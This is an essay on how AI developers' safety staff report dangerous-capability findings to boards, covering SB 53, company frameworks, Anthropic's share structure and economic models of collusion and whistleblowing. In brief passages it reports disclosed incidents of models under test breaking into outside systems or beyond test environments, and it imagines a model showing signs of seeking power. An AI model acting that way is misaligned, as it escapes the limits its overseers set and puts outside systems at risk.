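# Reporting Lines and the Loyalty of Control Teams for Dangerous AI Capabilities in a Crisis

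## Control teams, reporting lines and the meaning of loyalty

The companies that build the most capable AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, employ people to find out whether a new model could do serious harm and to limit that harm. Some of these people test whether the model can help a user make a biological weapon or break into computer networks. Others advise on whether the company should release it, or run the systems that restrict who can use it. They are ordinary employees, with managers, salaries and performance reviews. A board of directors or a similar body sits above the managers and usually has the right to overrule the chief executive.

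Suppose a control team finds that a model is dangerous, but the chief executive wants to release it anyway. The board has the right to stop the release but hasn't yet heard about the finding. The obvious course is for the team to tell the board and then do what the board decides. Whether its members would do that depends a good deal on who can fire them, which an organisation chart often doesn't show.

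### Who belongs to a control team

A control team is the staff of an AI developer who assess a dangerous capability, decide or advise on its use, or can restrict or stop it. A member might do only one of these jobs. A biologist who designs tests for weapons knowledge can warn of a danger but may have no say over the launch date and no way to stop the model. A senior adviser who recommends for or against the launch may never have run a test. An engineer who can take the model offline may not have heard about the results, and has no reason to act until somebody passes on the biologist's warning. These people can work in different departments under different managers, and they need not think of themselves as a team.

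The term "control team" is easy to confuse with "AI control", which in technical research means methods for keeping an AI model from doing harm even if the model is working against its developers. A control team is a group of people, and loyalty here means their loyalty rather than the model's.

Lawmakers have begun to define roughly the same group. California's SB 53, a September 2025 law on transparency at the largest AI developers, gives special protection to "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, a broad reading of this definition could include anyone who works on information security, and a narrow one only the safety staff who deal with catastrophic risk. The Institute thinks most employees whose work touches on AI safety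 probably qualify, whereas Tech Policy Press' *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* calls the definition quite narrow. Neither reading covers contractors, although developers often hire them to do safety testing.

Signatories of the EU AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025), a set of commitments for developers of general-purpose AI models, promise to define who at every level of the organisation is responsible for managing the most serious risks. That should make it easier to say who is on the control team, but it doesn't settle whom those people answer to.

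### What a reporting line consists of

An accountable body is a board, board committee or trust that has formal authority over management and a duty to answer for how it uses that authority. The Institute of Internal Auditors' *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024), the rulebook for auditors who check their own organisation's controls, use "board" for the highest body charged with governance, and allow the head of the organisation to count as the board where no such body exists. That fallback is useless for a control team, because the team would report to the person whose decision is in question.

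A reporting line is the formal relation that settles who directs a person, who judges their work and who must receive their findings. People speak of it as one thing ("she reports to the head of research"), but it bundles several powers, and these can lie in different hands. Here is how they might fall in an invented company, for the employee who runs its tests for dangerous capabilities:

| Power over the head of testing | Who holds it | How the organisation chart shows it |
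|---|---|---|
| Gives day-to-day orders | Head of research | Solid line |
| Appraises the work and sets pay | Head of research | The same solid line |
| Can dismiss | Chief executive | Not shown |
| Receives the findings | Head of research and the board's safety committee | Dotted line to the committee |

The company can truthfully tell a journalist that the head of testing reports to the board, but the committee can't tell her what to test next, give her a raise or keep her in her job.

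The Project Management Institute's *The Matrix Organization* says that solid lines on an organization chart normally join managers to their direct subordinates and dotted lines show advisory or less important relationships, but it warns that the meaning varies with local custom. A dotted line to a board committee could therefore mean a weekly private meeting or a slide deck twice a year. *Solid Line Reporting*, from the consultancy Global Integration, says that in a dispute an employee tends to defer to the solid-line manager, who usually sets the objectives and does the appraisal. This is a consultant's observation rather than a measurement, but there is no obvious reason AI companies would be exempt.

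Internal auditors have more exact terms for the same split. The chief auditor reports "functionally" to the board, which approves the auditors' mandate, plan and budget, and "administratively" to a manager, often the chief executive, who handles day-to-day employment matters. Under the Institute of Internal Auditors' rules, the board authorises the chief auditor's appointment and removal. It also meets the chief auditor without management present at least once a year, and preferably every quarter. But the board only gives senior management input on the chief auditor's appraisal and pay, so managers keep some power over the chief auditor's career even in a profession that emphasises independence.

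The chief executive already reports to the board, but a separate reporting line gives directors a report from someone else to check the executives' version against. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, notes that directors from outside the company serve part-time and depend on what executives tell them, and that executives may tell them what they think the board wants to hear.

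Schuett's proposal concerns auditors, who stay out of operations and judge whether other people's methods of managing risk work. A control team is usually part of the operation. It runs the tests, proposes the safeguards and argues about the launch. If it also certifies that its own safeguards work, it is judging its own work, and reporting to the board doesn't solve that problem. Auditors face an equivalent problem when the chief auditor runs an area, so their rules require an outside party to check it.

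### Receiving reports and holding power over a career

The Institute of Internal Auditors' *Chief Audit Executive's Guide to Domain III* (2024) says that if the chief auditor reported to management and only briefed the board on matters of interest, the board would have no assurance of getting an unbiased view. It also warns that the reporting line to the board might seem to exist "in form but not substance" if managers could dismiss the chief auditor without the board's input.

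Whoever writes a report to the board chooses what goes in it and knows who will decide on their next promotion. Even without an order from a manager, a tester who expects trouble can pick the milder of two defensible phrasings, and directors who read the report can't see the stronger one. Sometimes the pressure is more direct. Schuett imagines an engineer who becomes convinced that a model shows early signs of seeking power, while the research lead wants to release it and threatens to fire the engineer for speaking up. A right to send findings to the board does little to protect that engineer unless somebody on the board can also block the dismissal.

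OpenAI has had something close to this gap. In *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation*, the legal researcher Caputo (2024) objected that, under OpenAI's rules at the time, the board relied on an internal group for information to check the chief executive, who also appointed that group.

Job protection also fails if the board doesn't get the information it needs. If the directors must approve any dismissal from the control team but its findings go only to the head of research, the staff are protected and the board still won't know what they found. Managers can also weaken a team without firing anyone. The auditors' standards list several ways of doing this as threats to independence, such as handing over data late, restricting access to people and records, cutting the budget until the work can't be done, and pressing for changes to the findings. All of these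 would work against a team that tests AI models, which can't find much without computing time and access to the model.

A team need not take every result to the directors. The auditors' guide advises talking to senior management first in most cases, and going directly to the board when the matter concerns a senior manager or when managers are trying to limit access. The case at the start of this section, in which the chief executive already knows of the danger and wants to continue, seems to call for going directly to the board.

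### What loyalty asks for

In everyday speech, loyalty to a company often means not making trouble for it. Schuett uses the word in roughly this sense when he writes that insiders may keep quiet about misconduct because their personal values conflict with loyalty. Loyalty to an accountable body, by contrast, means telling that body the truth, carrying out its lawful decisions, and refusing orders that bypass it.

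A person can do one of these and fail at another. Suppose a tester changes "the model gave working instructions" to "the model showed some relevant knowledge", then helps carry out the release that the board approves because of that sentence. The tester has followed every instruction but deceived the board. An engineer who tells the directors everything, hears them vote for a limited release, and then quietly leaves the model locked because the vote seemed foolish is honest but disobedient. A deputy might report truthfully and follow the board's decisions for years, until the chief executive calls one night and wants a suspended model back online before the directors hear of it. If the deputy does it and confesses in the morning, the confession is truthful, but the model has been running all night against the board's decision.

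A control team that refuses to bypass the board should still take orders from the chief executive. The board appoints the chief executive to run the company, so most of the chief executive's orders carry the board's authority. An order bypasses the board if it reverses a board decision or makes a decision that the company's rules reserve for the board. An order to hide a finding that the board is entitled to see also bypasses the board, though less visibly.

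The difficult period is before the board has decided anything. The chief executive might say that the release will go ahead on Thursday as planned and that the directors can discuss the test results at their meeting the following week. This doesn't defy the board, but a company can't recall a model once it has published the files, so a later vote to stop the release would achieve very little. The control team therefore has to tell the board the truth early enough for the board to act. A formal channel can easily be too slow. SB 53 requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel and to update the board on the disclosures every quarter, so a developer that does only the minimum could inform its directors long after the release.

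An engineer who takes the model offline until the board meets, without the authority to do so, is making a decision that belongs to someone else. This is easier to excuse than most unauthorized actions because a company can usually undo a pause, but a pause can also be extremely expensive. A company that wants its staff to be able to pause a model needs to give them that right in advance.

### When the board is the problem

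A board that deserves obedience can still make mistakes. The directors might hear the whole finding, ask sensible questions and vote to release the model anyway. If the decision is lawful, loyalty requires the staff to carry it out, even though people may die if the staff are right about the model. Loyalty has the advantage of keeping dangerous decisions with people who have to answer for them, but it doesn't guarantee good decisions. A team member can still object on the record, ask for other work or resign without deceiving or bypassing anyone. But exaggerating the test results to frighten the directors breaks the duty of truth as surely as softening them does, even when the motive is better.

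Unlawful decisions are easier to deal with, at least in principle, because loyalty covers only lawful ones. A tester who refuses the board's order to give a regulator false results has not been disloyal.

The hardest decision is one that is lawful but looks catastrophic. In California, according to the Institute for Law & AI, covered employees may now tell the state's Attorney General or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger to the public, even if nobody has broken a law, and their employer may not retaliate. The danger must stem from a "catastrophic risk", which means a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident of certain listed kinds will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than a billion dollars of damage. An employee who can't tell whether the likely toll is 40 or 400 may well hesitate. The report also might not stop anything, because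 the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene when no law has been broken. The state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, which is little for a developer with revenue above $500 million, although the employee can also sue for damages.

Going outside in this way breaks with the board's decision, but it may still be right. Loyalty to an accountable body is one of several duties, and it weakens as the harm grows and as the body stops being accountable to anyone.

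### The kinds of crisis pressure

Most of these conflicts stay mild while there is time to talk. Crisis pressure means that the stakes rise sharply and time is short, so people have a lot to lose by reporting, delaying or refusing. Schuett argues that even in ordinary times, the expense of a pause gives the people involved a strong incentive to conclude that the safeguards are good enough. Several kinds of event can make that incentive much stronger.

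After a rival releases a model, a developer loses customers with each further week of testing. During a funding round or share listing, a bad test result can lower the price investors will pay, so staff who own shares also stand to lose money. An incident such as a model attacking outside computers leaves only hours for decisions that would normally take a board weeks, and tempts staff to act first and report later. When a government demands that a developer hand over a model or hold it back, staff may receive orders that conflict with the board's. In a fight over who leads the company, even employees who intend to obey the accountable body may not know who still has the right to speak for it.

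## Who reports to whom at the leading AI developers

OpenAI's directors can delay the release of a model, but they learn about its safety tests from the company's leaders, who may want to release it. An outside trust elects most of Anthropic's board but can't fire the chief executive. Meta's chief executive holds most of the shareholder votes, so he can choose the directors who oversee him.

The table shows how a finding about a dangerous capability moves up the reporting line at five developers. Companies often rewrite their safety frameworks, and the entries on who decides at OpenAI and Google DeepMind are based on versions from 2025.

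| Developer | Who assesses | Who decides | Who can overrule | Who appoints and dismisses the decider | What the board must hear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety staff, then the Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a delegate | Safety and Security Committee, full board | Company board, whose directors the nonprofit appoints | Safety evaluations for major releases |
| Anthropic | Staff who prepare the risk reports | Chief executive and chief science officer | Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust, on big advances | Board, most of which the trust elects | Big capability advances; otherwise unclear |
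| Google DeepMind | Safety staff | Internal councils of senior staff | Google's chief executive | Google's management, under Alphabet's board | Unclear |
| Meta | Safety staff | Senior management | Mark Zuckerberg | Zuckerberg | Unclear |
| xAI | Unclear | Unclear | Elon Musk | Musk | Unclear |

SB 53's quarterly updates on staff disclosures set a minimum for the last column.

### A finding at OpenAI

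Suppose a tester at OpenAI finds that an unreleased model can guide a beginner through growing a dangerous virus. The result goes to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), a group of senior staff who review such findings. Under the April 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's rules for dangerous capabilities, the SAG judged whether the model had crossed a danger threshold and whether the safeguards were good enough, then made a recommendation to the chief executive or his delegate, who could reject it. The SAG can therefore influence the decision but not veto it, and Caputo's objection that the chief executive appointed its members applies to that influence too.

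The Safety and Security Committee (SSC), a committee of directors, is above the chief executive. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) describes its role. Company leadership briefs the SSC on safety evaluations for major releases, and together with the full board it can delay a release until the company addresses safety concerns. The SSC also receives regular reports on technical assessments and models' behavior after release, and it approves the framework that defines when a model is fit to launch.

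So the tester's finding reaches the SSC through the people whose decision the SSC is supposed to check. OpenAI also promised the committee "regular engagement" with representatives of the safety and security teams. This could become a second channel to the directors, one that bypasses the managers they oversee. But the announcement included no right for the tester to call a meeting, and it didn't specify who picks the representatives or whether their managers attend.

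The power to delay a launch also doesn't help if the danger appears before anyone plans a release, and a company can use a powerful model internally for months. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have all disclosed incidents in which models under test got into outside systems or beyond their test environments. A committee that hears mainly about launches could learn of such an incident only after the model had done damage.

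### Two boards and Paul Christiano's seats

OpenAI has two boards, one for the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation and one for the company that builds and sells the models. Since a restructuring in October 2025, the Foundation has appointed the company's directors and can remove them. The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) belongs to the Foundation's board. In the restructuring, Delaware's attorney general obtained terms that let the SSC require safeguards, up to halting a release, even where OpenAI's own thresholds would allow it.

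In 2024 the SSC had four members: Zico Kolter, a machine-learning professor, as chair; Adam D'Angelo, Quora's chief executive; Paul Nakasone, a retired general; and Nicole Seligman, Sony's former general counsel. After the restructuring, the other three members also sat on the company's board. The Delaware terms barred Kolter, as the SSC's chair, from that board but let him attend its meetings as an observer.

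The overlap helps because directors who sit on both boards already know the company's plans and can vote on whether to keep the chief executive. But they also share responsibility for those plans, so a director who approved a huge data-centre contract may be slow to believe later that the model meant to pay for it is unsafe. Kolter has less of this problem, but he can't vote on who runs the company.

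Paul Christiano became an OpenAI director in September 2026. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, founded the Alignment Research Center and later advised the US government's AI standards centre. His *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) mentions seats on the nonprofit board and the SSC, whereas Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* also puts him on the company's board. His statement is more direct evidence, but it is short and could easily have left out a seat. If he is not on the company's board, he can help to delay a release and to choose the company's directors, but has no direct vote on hiring or firing the chief executive.

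Christiano's appointment probably adds more to the SSC's understanding than to its powers. If someone has already explained away a tester's bad result, a committee of lawyers and generals may not notice, but Christiano can read the evaluation himself. He has also written that the AI industry, including OpenAI, isn't on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level, and he put that risk at 15% over three years. Staff with bad news therefore have some reason to expect him to listen, if they can reach him. He asks outsiders to judge OpenAI by behaviour and results that they can verify, which seems the right way to judge the committee too.

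### Who signs off at Anthropic

Anthropic's rules for dangerous models are in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it rewrote as version 3.0 in February 2026. In his detailed review, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz counts four points at which somebody can veto a big advance in capabilities: the chief science officer, the chief executive, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company. On paper, this gives more people the power to refuse than OpenAI's rules do.

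Mowshowitz is nonetheless scathing about the policy. He finds no gate that a model must pass before release and thinks Anthropic can just release things. This is consistent with his list of vetoes only if they apply to major advances and not to ordinary releases. Anthropic has to make a strong argument that a model is safe, but it also judges whether the argument is strong, and it can change the policy at any time. He worries that a company can always convince itself when enough money depends on the answer. That may be too harsh on the people involved, but a control team that wants to stop a launch would find it easier to point to a fixed limit than to dispute the strength of a safety argument.

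Under the policy, Anthropic also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering threats, evidence and safeguards. It updates the analysis when it releases a new model, or within 30 days of realising that a model in internal use calls for an update. Thirty days is reasonable for careful analysis but far too long for the directors to wait if the model is already attacking somebody's network, so they would need to hear some other way. The policy requires outside review of the reports only in certain circumstances.

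Version 2.2 of the policy, which the rewrite replaced, had a separate route for reporting breaches of the policy. Staff could report a breach anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy, who regularly updated the board on serious cases. Reports about the officer could go to members of the board, but the board depended on the officer to pass on any others.

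Version 3.0 does address one danger from inside the company. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's security must now protect against insiders, and Anthropic recommends that the whole industry guard against insiders up to and including the chief executive. Although these measures concern theft or misuse of a model rather than dishonest reports, Anthropic is acknowledging that a chief executive could be the threat.

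### Why the trust can't dismiss the chief executive

Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) divides its common stock into five classes, and votes don't follow money:

| Class | Who holds it | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| T | LTBT | Elects and removes a majority of the directors |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote, including elections for the other directors |
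| A | Public investors, founders and others | The remaining 49.9% of the general vote |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Votes on certain limited matters |
| N | Mainly business partners | No vote unless the law requires one |

The trust elects four of the seven members of Anthropic's board, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The founders' single Class F share is enough to decide the other three seats.

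Shareholders elect directors, and directors hire and fire the chief executive. The trust is a shareholder with one unusually powerful share, so it can change who sits on the board but can't make the board's decisions. NDTV Profit draws the same conclusion from the filing, which gives the trust no direct power to dismiss Dario Amodei.

If the trustees learned on a Friday that the chief executive would release a dangerous model on Monday with the support of the four directors they elected, they would have to agree to remove those directors and find willing replacements. The new directors would then need to understand the finding that the model is dangerous, meet and vote. If the founders' three directors sided with the chief executive, all four new directors would have to vote against him to outvote them. They wouldn't be bound to follow the trustees' wishes. Because Anthropic is a public benefit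 corporation, they must weigh investors' money, the interests of people the company affects and its stated mission, and they might honestly conclude that he should stay.

The LTBT's power to replace directors works much better over a few months than in a crisis that lasts a weekend. Directors who know that the trustees can replace them have a reason to ask hard questions early, and a chief executive who knows this has a reason to answer them.

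The trustees can use this power only if they know that something is wrong. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists four trustees for the trust's five seats. Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, runs a global health organisation, Richard Fontaine runs a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke chaired the Federal Reserve and Christopher Stubbs is a physicist. None is an AI safety researcher by trade, so they depend heavily on others to tell them what the tests mean. CNA reports that the trust advises Anthropic's leadership on major decisions about AI risk. Under the company's charter before the share sale, it also received advance notice of certain key board actions, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. Such notice is useful, but it doesn't give the trustees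 a right to see test results.

Anthropic's board has its own safety and risk committee. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* lists the members as Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. They seem the natural people for a worried control team to approach first. Stock-exchange rules normally require independent directors on the committee that nominates board members, but the trust's power over the board exempts Anthropic from this. Although the trust was set up to watch over management, the company has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and the chief executive's sister, on the nominating committee.

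### How much the founders can resist

The trust's strength is disputed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, argues that the founders will largely run Anthropic for as long as their Class F share lasts, and that together with the employees they can overrule the trust. If he is right, the people with the most money at stake could override trustees who were chosen because they have no financial stake. But the trust already has the right to elect a majority of the board, and the founders' 50.1% doesn't extend to those seats. His claim is more convincing as a prediction about who would win a dispute than as a description of formal voting rights.

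Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* explains that each remaining founder has one vote on how to cast the founders' share. If most of them can't agree, Lichtenberg reports, the share is split in the same proportions as the public's votes. The founders' share expires once there have been fewer than three of the seven founders left for 90 days, while the trust's share has no expiry date.

Ordinary investors can't outvote either group, which protects the directors from shareholders who object to an expensive pause, but the staff are still exposed to the share price. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, and The Tech Portal reports that most existing holders can't sell for up to 180 days, although employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings from the first day. A tester who reports an alarming result that winter may have most of her savings in shares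 she can't yet sell, and her report could lower their price. The company has also committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with about $70 billion due within twelve months.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Under Google DeepMind's 2025 framework, plans for dealing with a dangerous capability go for approval to internal councils, such as its AGI Safety Council, made up of senior staff rather than directors. Above them are Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, then Google's chief executive Sundar Pichai, then the board of the parent company, Alphabet. A finding has to pass through more managers than at OpenAI or Anthropic before it reaches a director, and each of them could leave out awkward details. Alphabet's board also has to oversee advertising, phones and cloud computing. The company's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin,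 hold a majority of the shareholder votes and could replace that board.

At Meta, Zuckerberg is chief executive, chairs the board, and controls most of the votes through a special class of shares. Directors can still disagree with him, and their legal duties are to the company. But a control team that bypassed him and took a finding to the board would be appealing to directors who need his votes to keep their seats.

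Musk has similar control over xAI, which became part of his rocket company SpaceX in February 2026. xAI's 2025 framework promised to name "risk owners" responsible for dealing with particular risks. It isn't clear who a risk owner could turn to if they disagreed with Musk.

One argument for strong founder control is that a founder who cares about safety can pause a model without asking investors. Zuckerberg or Musk could order a pause faster than any committee could. This makes the control team useful as an adviser, but the team has no one to appeal to if the founder wants to press ahead.

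### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" being the administration's new term for AI). Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers that companies training and deploying the most advanced models should set up:

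1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and that keep models from breaking into outside systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether these controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator who also checks the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that oversees and receives reports from the staff who run the controls and from both sets of auditors, and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

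With these layers, directors could compare several accounts of the same failure, and control teams would no longer have to certify their own safeguards.

But the committee's power over the staff consists mostly of receiving their reports. Neither Mascellino nor the law firm Crowell & Moring's summary, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), lists any rule about who appoints the head of the internal team, sets that person's pay or must approve a dismissal. A company could have all four layers in place and still leave these powers with its chief executive. The summaries also give no deadline for reporting a finding, so a company could wait for the next scheduled meeting. The committee could also be called "independent" even if one person controls the votes that elect it.

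The accord also carries no legal penalty. It is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements, though Trump called it morally binding. The signatories accept that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense. In the meantime, they plan to meet regularly to set safety standards. Crowell & Moring thinks this may raise antitrust concerns, since plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to slow AI development.

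### The EU Code and the framework scores

The safety chapter of the EU's 2025 Code of Practice divides responsibility in a similar way but is more specific about who does what. A committee of the board, or another suitable independent body, oversees how the company manages the most serious risks. Executives who run research or product development are responsible for the risks their work creates. Another executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors them, and must not also be in charge of research or products. Internal or external auditors tell the board whether the arrangement is adequate.

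The separate executive is the Code's most useful addition. Under the accord, the head of research could supervise the team that checks research. The Code puts monitoring under an executive who isn't responsible for launching products, and it requires companies to give the people responsible for it enough staff, information and computing power. But that executive may still report to the chief executive, and the Code doesn't require the board to approve the executive's dismissal.

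A company can show that it complies with the EU's AI Act by following the Code, so the Code is tied to binding law, unlike the accord. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole Code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025) graded the published frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria taken from risk management in safety-critical industries. Governance was one of four headings, alongside identifying, analysing and treating risks. Overall scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and a company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would have scored only 52%.

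These grades are for documents and may not reflect what the companies do. A company can publish an excellent rule for taking bad news to the board and then ignore it, and a safety chief at a company with no such rule might still phone a director every week. Anthropic also replaced its policy two months after the study came out, so some of the graded documents are out of date.

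## Why a truthful report can fail when the stakes rise

A rule for reporting bad news to the board can fail even if everyone follows it. The directors might get a report on time, read it carefully and approve a release they would have stopped if they had known what the testers knew. Economists have studied how this happens, mostly with ordinary companies in mind, and two of their models fit a control team fairly well.

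### The right to decide and control over the decision

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) defines formal authority as the right to decide and real authority as effective control over the decision. Whoever has the information tends to hold real authority.

Their model has a principal, who holds the right to decide, and an agent, who works for her. One of their examples is a board and its management. The two sides face several possible projects, some of them disastrous. At first neither side knows which is which, and both try to find out. If the board succeeds, it picks the project it likes best, whatever management proposes. If only management succeeds, it proposes its own favourite, and the board can accept that or do nothing. When the two sides' interests overlap at least somewhat, the board expects to do better by accepting, so it approves. Management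 then gets its way even though the directors are making the best decision they can with what they know.

Let p be the chance that the board finds out for itself and s the chance that management does. V is the value to the board of its best option, and c is the fraction of V that the board can expect from management's favourite. Leaving aside the cost of the board's own research, the board can expect

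pV + (1 − p)scV

The first term covers the decisions that the board really makes, and the second covers those it merely signs. With invented values of 0.2 for p and 0.9 for s, the board decides 20% of the time, management decides 72% of the time, and in the other 8% neither knows enough to act.

Urgency makes this worse. In one version of the model, the board can keep investigating after it receives a proposal, but waiting reduces profit. The sooner the project would become obsolete, the less the board investigates, and a board that trusts management enough doesn't check at all. If a rival's launch cut p from 0.2 to 0.05, management would in effect make the decision about 86% of the time, even though the company's rules hadn't changed. Overloading the board has a similar effect, which is a worry for a board like Alphabet's that oversees many businesses. Adding directors may not help, because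 each has less reason to investigate if the others might do it.

Giving the board more power can leave it less informed. A manager whose aims differ a lot from the board's will tell the directors less about a project, because they are more likely to overrule him if they understand it. If their aims are close, the board's authority can encourage him to share information. Giving a safety committee a new veto therefore gives some executives a reason to be vague, unless the committee can also get information from someone else.

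Aghion and Tirole suggest a solution in a footnote. A board that knows some projects would seriously harm it can refuse to approve anything until management produces evidence that rules those projects out. The evidence must be "hard" information, meaning that the board can verify it. Test logs might qualify if a director such as Christiano can read them, but a statement that the team is comfortable with the safeguards doesn't. The board must also be willing to delay a release until it gets the evidence, which is harder under the pressure of a crisis.

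### A supervisor whom management can win over

Aghion and Tirole's basic model has no control team. Tirole's *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1985) puts a supervisor between the principal and the agent. The supervisor watches the agent, reports to the principal, and sometimes finds evidence the agent would prefer to hide. The supervisor can't forge evidence but can claim to have found nothing, so the agent has a reason to offer something in return for silence. The principal can prevent such a deal by making an honest report worth at least as much to the supervisor as anything the agent would offer. Tirole concludes that such coalitions can considerably reduce both supervision and communication within a hierarchy.

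At an AI developer, the control team is the supervisor and the executives are the agent. The team could deliver its required report to the board on schedule and write that the tests were inconclusive. Executives don't need to bribe the team with cash to get such a report. They can offer promotion, shares, more computing time or simply another year of getting along well, and the two sides may never say that they have a deal.

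A control team can also agree not to look for dangerous capabilities. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) extends Tirole's model to an agent who pays the supervisor to stop monitoring. A control team might agree to postpone its longest and most expensive test until after the launch. The directors would find this hard to spot, because every report they receive would be true.

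Rewards are less effective at keeping cautious staff honest. Faure-Grimaud et al. (2005), in *Risk Averse Supervisors and the Efficiency of Collusion*, find that the more risk-averse the supervisor is, the more it costs the principal to fight collusion. A bonus for finding a problem is uncertain income, so a tester with a mortgage may prefer the steadier benefits of keeping their boss happy.

Tirole's model also suggests why an arrangement that has worked for years can fail suddenly. As the executives' own stake grows, they can justify offering the control team more for its silence, but the board is unlikely to raise the rewards for honesty as quickly.

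### A condition for speaking up

The condition below is a simplification made for this text, and neither model contains it. A person reports a finding if

R + M ≥ kB + (1 − q)L

R is the reward for reporting, and M is the personal burden of staying silent, such as guilt. B is management's gain from silence, and k is the share of B that reaches this person through equity or promotion. L is the loss from retaliation, and q is the chance that protection against retaliation works. R, M, B and L are measured in months of the person's pay. All the values are invented, and R is 2, M is 10 and L is 12 throughout.

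| Situation | R + M | kB | (1 − q)L | kB + (1 − q)L | Reports? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm times (k = 0.1, B = 20, q = 0.5) | 12 | 2 | 6 | 8 | Yes |
| Crisis (B rises to 200) | 12 | 20 | 6 | 26 | No |
| Crisis with perfect protection (q = 1) | 12 | 20 | 0 | 20 | No |
| Crisis with a smaller share (k = 0.02, q = 0.5) | 12 | 4 | 6 | 10 | Yes |

In calm times, fear of retaliation is most of what holds this person back, so staff who are asked what would help them speak up will probably ask for protection. In the crisis, the person's share of management's gain makes up 20 of the 26 months of pay holding them back, and protection against retaliation can't reduce that share. With half protection, the person stays silent once B exceeds 60 months of pay. Perfect protection only raises that limit to 120 months.

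Protection still matters after the board has cut the share. Managers may retaliate more harshly in a crisis. If that doubles L to 24 in the last row, the total rises to 16 and the person stays silent again. The chance that protection works would then have to rise to at least two-thirds for the person to report.

These results depend heavily on the assumption that B rises tenfold while M stays the same. A crisis can also make the danger more vivid, and if M rose to 24, the person would report even with the full share. The condition also assumes that people decide alone, although staff watch what their colleagues do, and that guilt can be measured in months of pay, which many people would reject.

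Owning shares doesn't always give employees a reason to stay silent. If the danger is likely to become public before they can sell, an early warning might protect the value of their shares. They have the most reason to stay silent when they expect to sell first, or doubt that anyone will ever trace the harm to the model.

### Stock options and the price of retaliation

Some evidence suggests that companies use equity to keep staff quiet. Call, Kedia and Rajgopal (2016), in *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, found that companies granted ordinary employees more stock options while misreporting their finances. Misreporting companies that granted more options were also more likely to avoid whistleblowing allegations. *CFO* reports that the options averaged 2.49% of total shares at the misreporting companies, against 1.62% at the comparison companies.

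This doesn't prove that the options kept employees quiet. Sloan's *Discussion of: Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting* calls the evidence "largely circumstantial" and asks for more research to rule out other explanations. For instance, a company short of cash might pay its staff in options and also be tempted to overstate its results. Holderness, Huffman and Lewis-Western (2019) tested for cash constraints in a related study, *Rank and File Equity Compensation and Earnings Management*. They found that companies managed their earnings more as option pay for ordinary staff rose, and that cash constraints didn't explain the link. The link was weaker where monitoring was more intense, so boards that want to keep paying staff in shares may be able to reduce the risk through closer monitoring.

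The cost of retaliation is better documented. *How Costly is Whistleblowing?*, by Dey, Heese and Perez Cavazos, covers up to 1,168 people who sued companies for allegedly defrauding the US government. According to the lawsuits, the companies fired the whistleblower in more than a third of cases and did not retaliate in only 21%. One, five and ten years after the lawsuit, the whistleblowers' annual incomes, estimated from where they lived, were 7.3% to 8.6% lower than those of similar colleagues. That is about a month's pay per year, so an L of 12 months isn't unreasonable. Ordinary employees bore most of the loss, while middle and senior managers seemed to lose little, so a junior tester may need much more protection than the head of safety. But someone who writes to a board committee would presumably suffer less than someone who takes the drastic step of suing their employer.

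Employees seem to report more problems when losing their jobs would hurt them less. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) studied large increases in US unemployment benefits. After the increases, employees filed more workplace safety complaints, mainly at companies where retaliation was more likely. Regulators also found more violations and imposed more penalties as a result, so at least some of the extra complaints were probably valid.

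### What gets lost on the way up

People keep quiet out of uncertainty as well as fear of retaliation. Heese and Leonelli (2025), in *The Effects of Regulators Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing*, note that employees are often unsure whether regulators will investigate their tips. A tester may have the same doubt about her own directors, especially if her warning has to pass through several managers to reach them.

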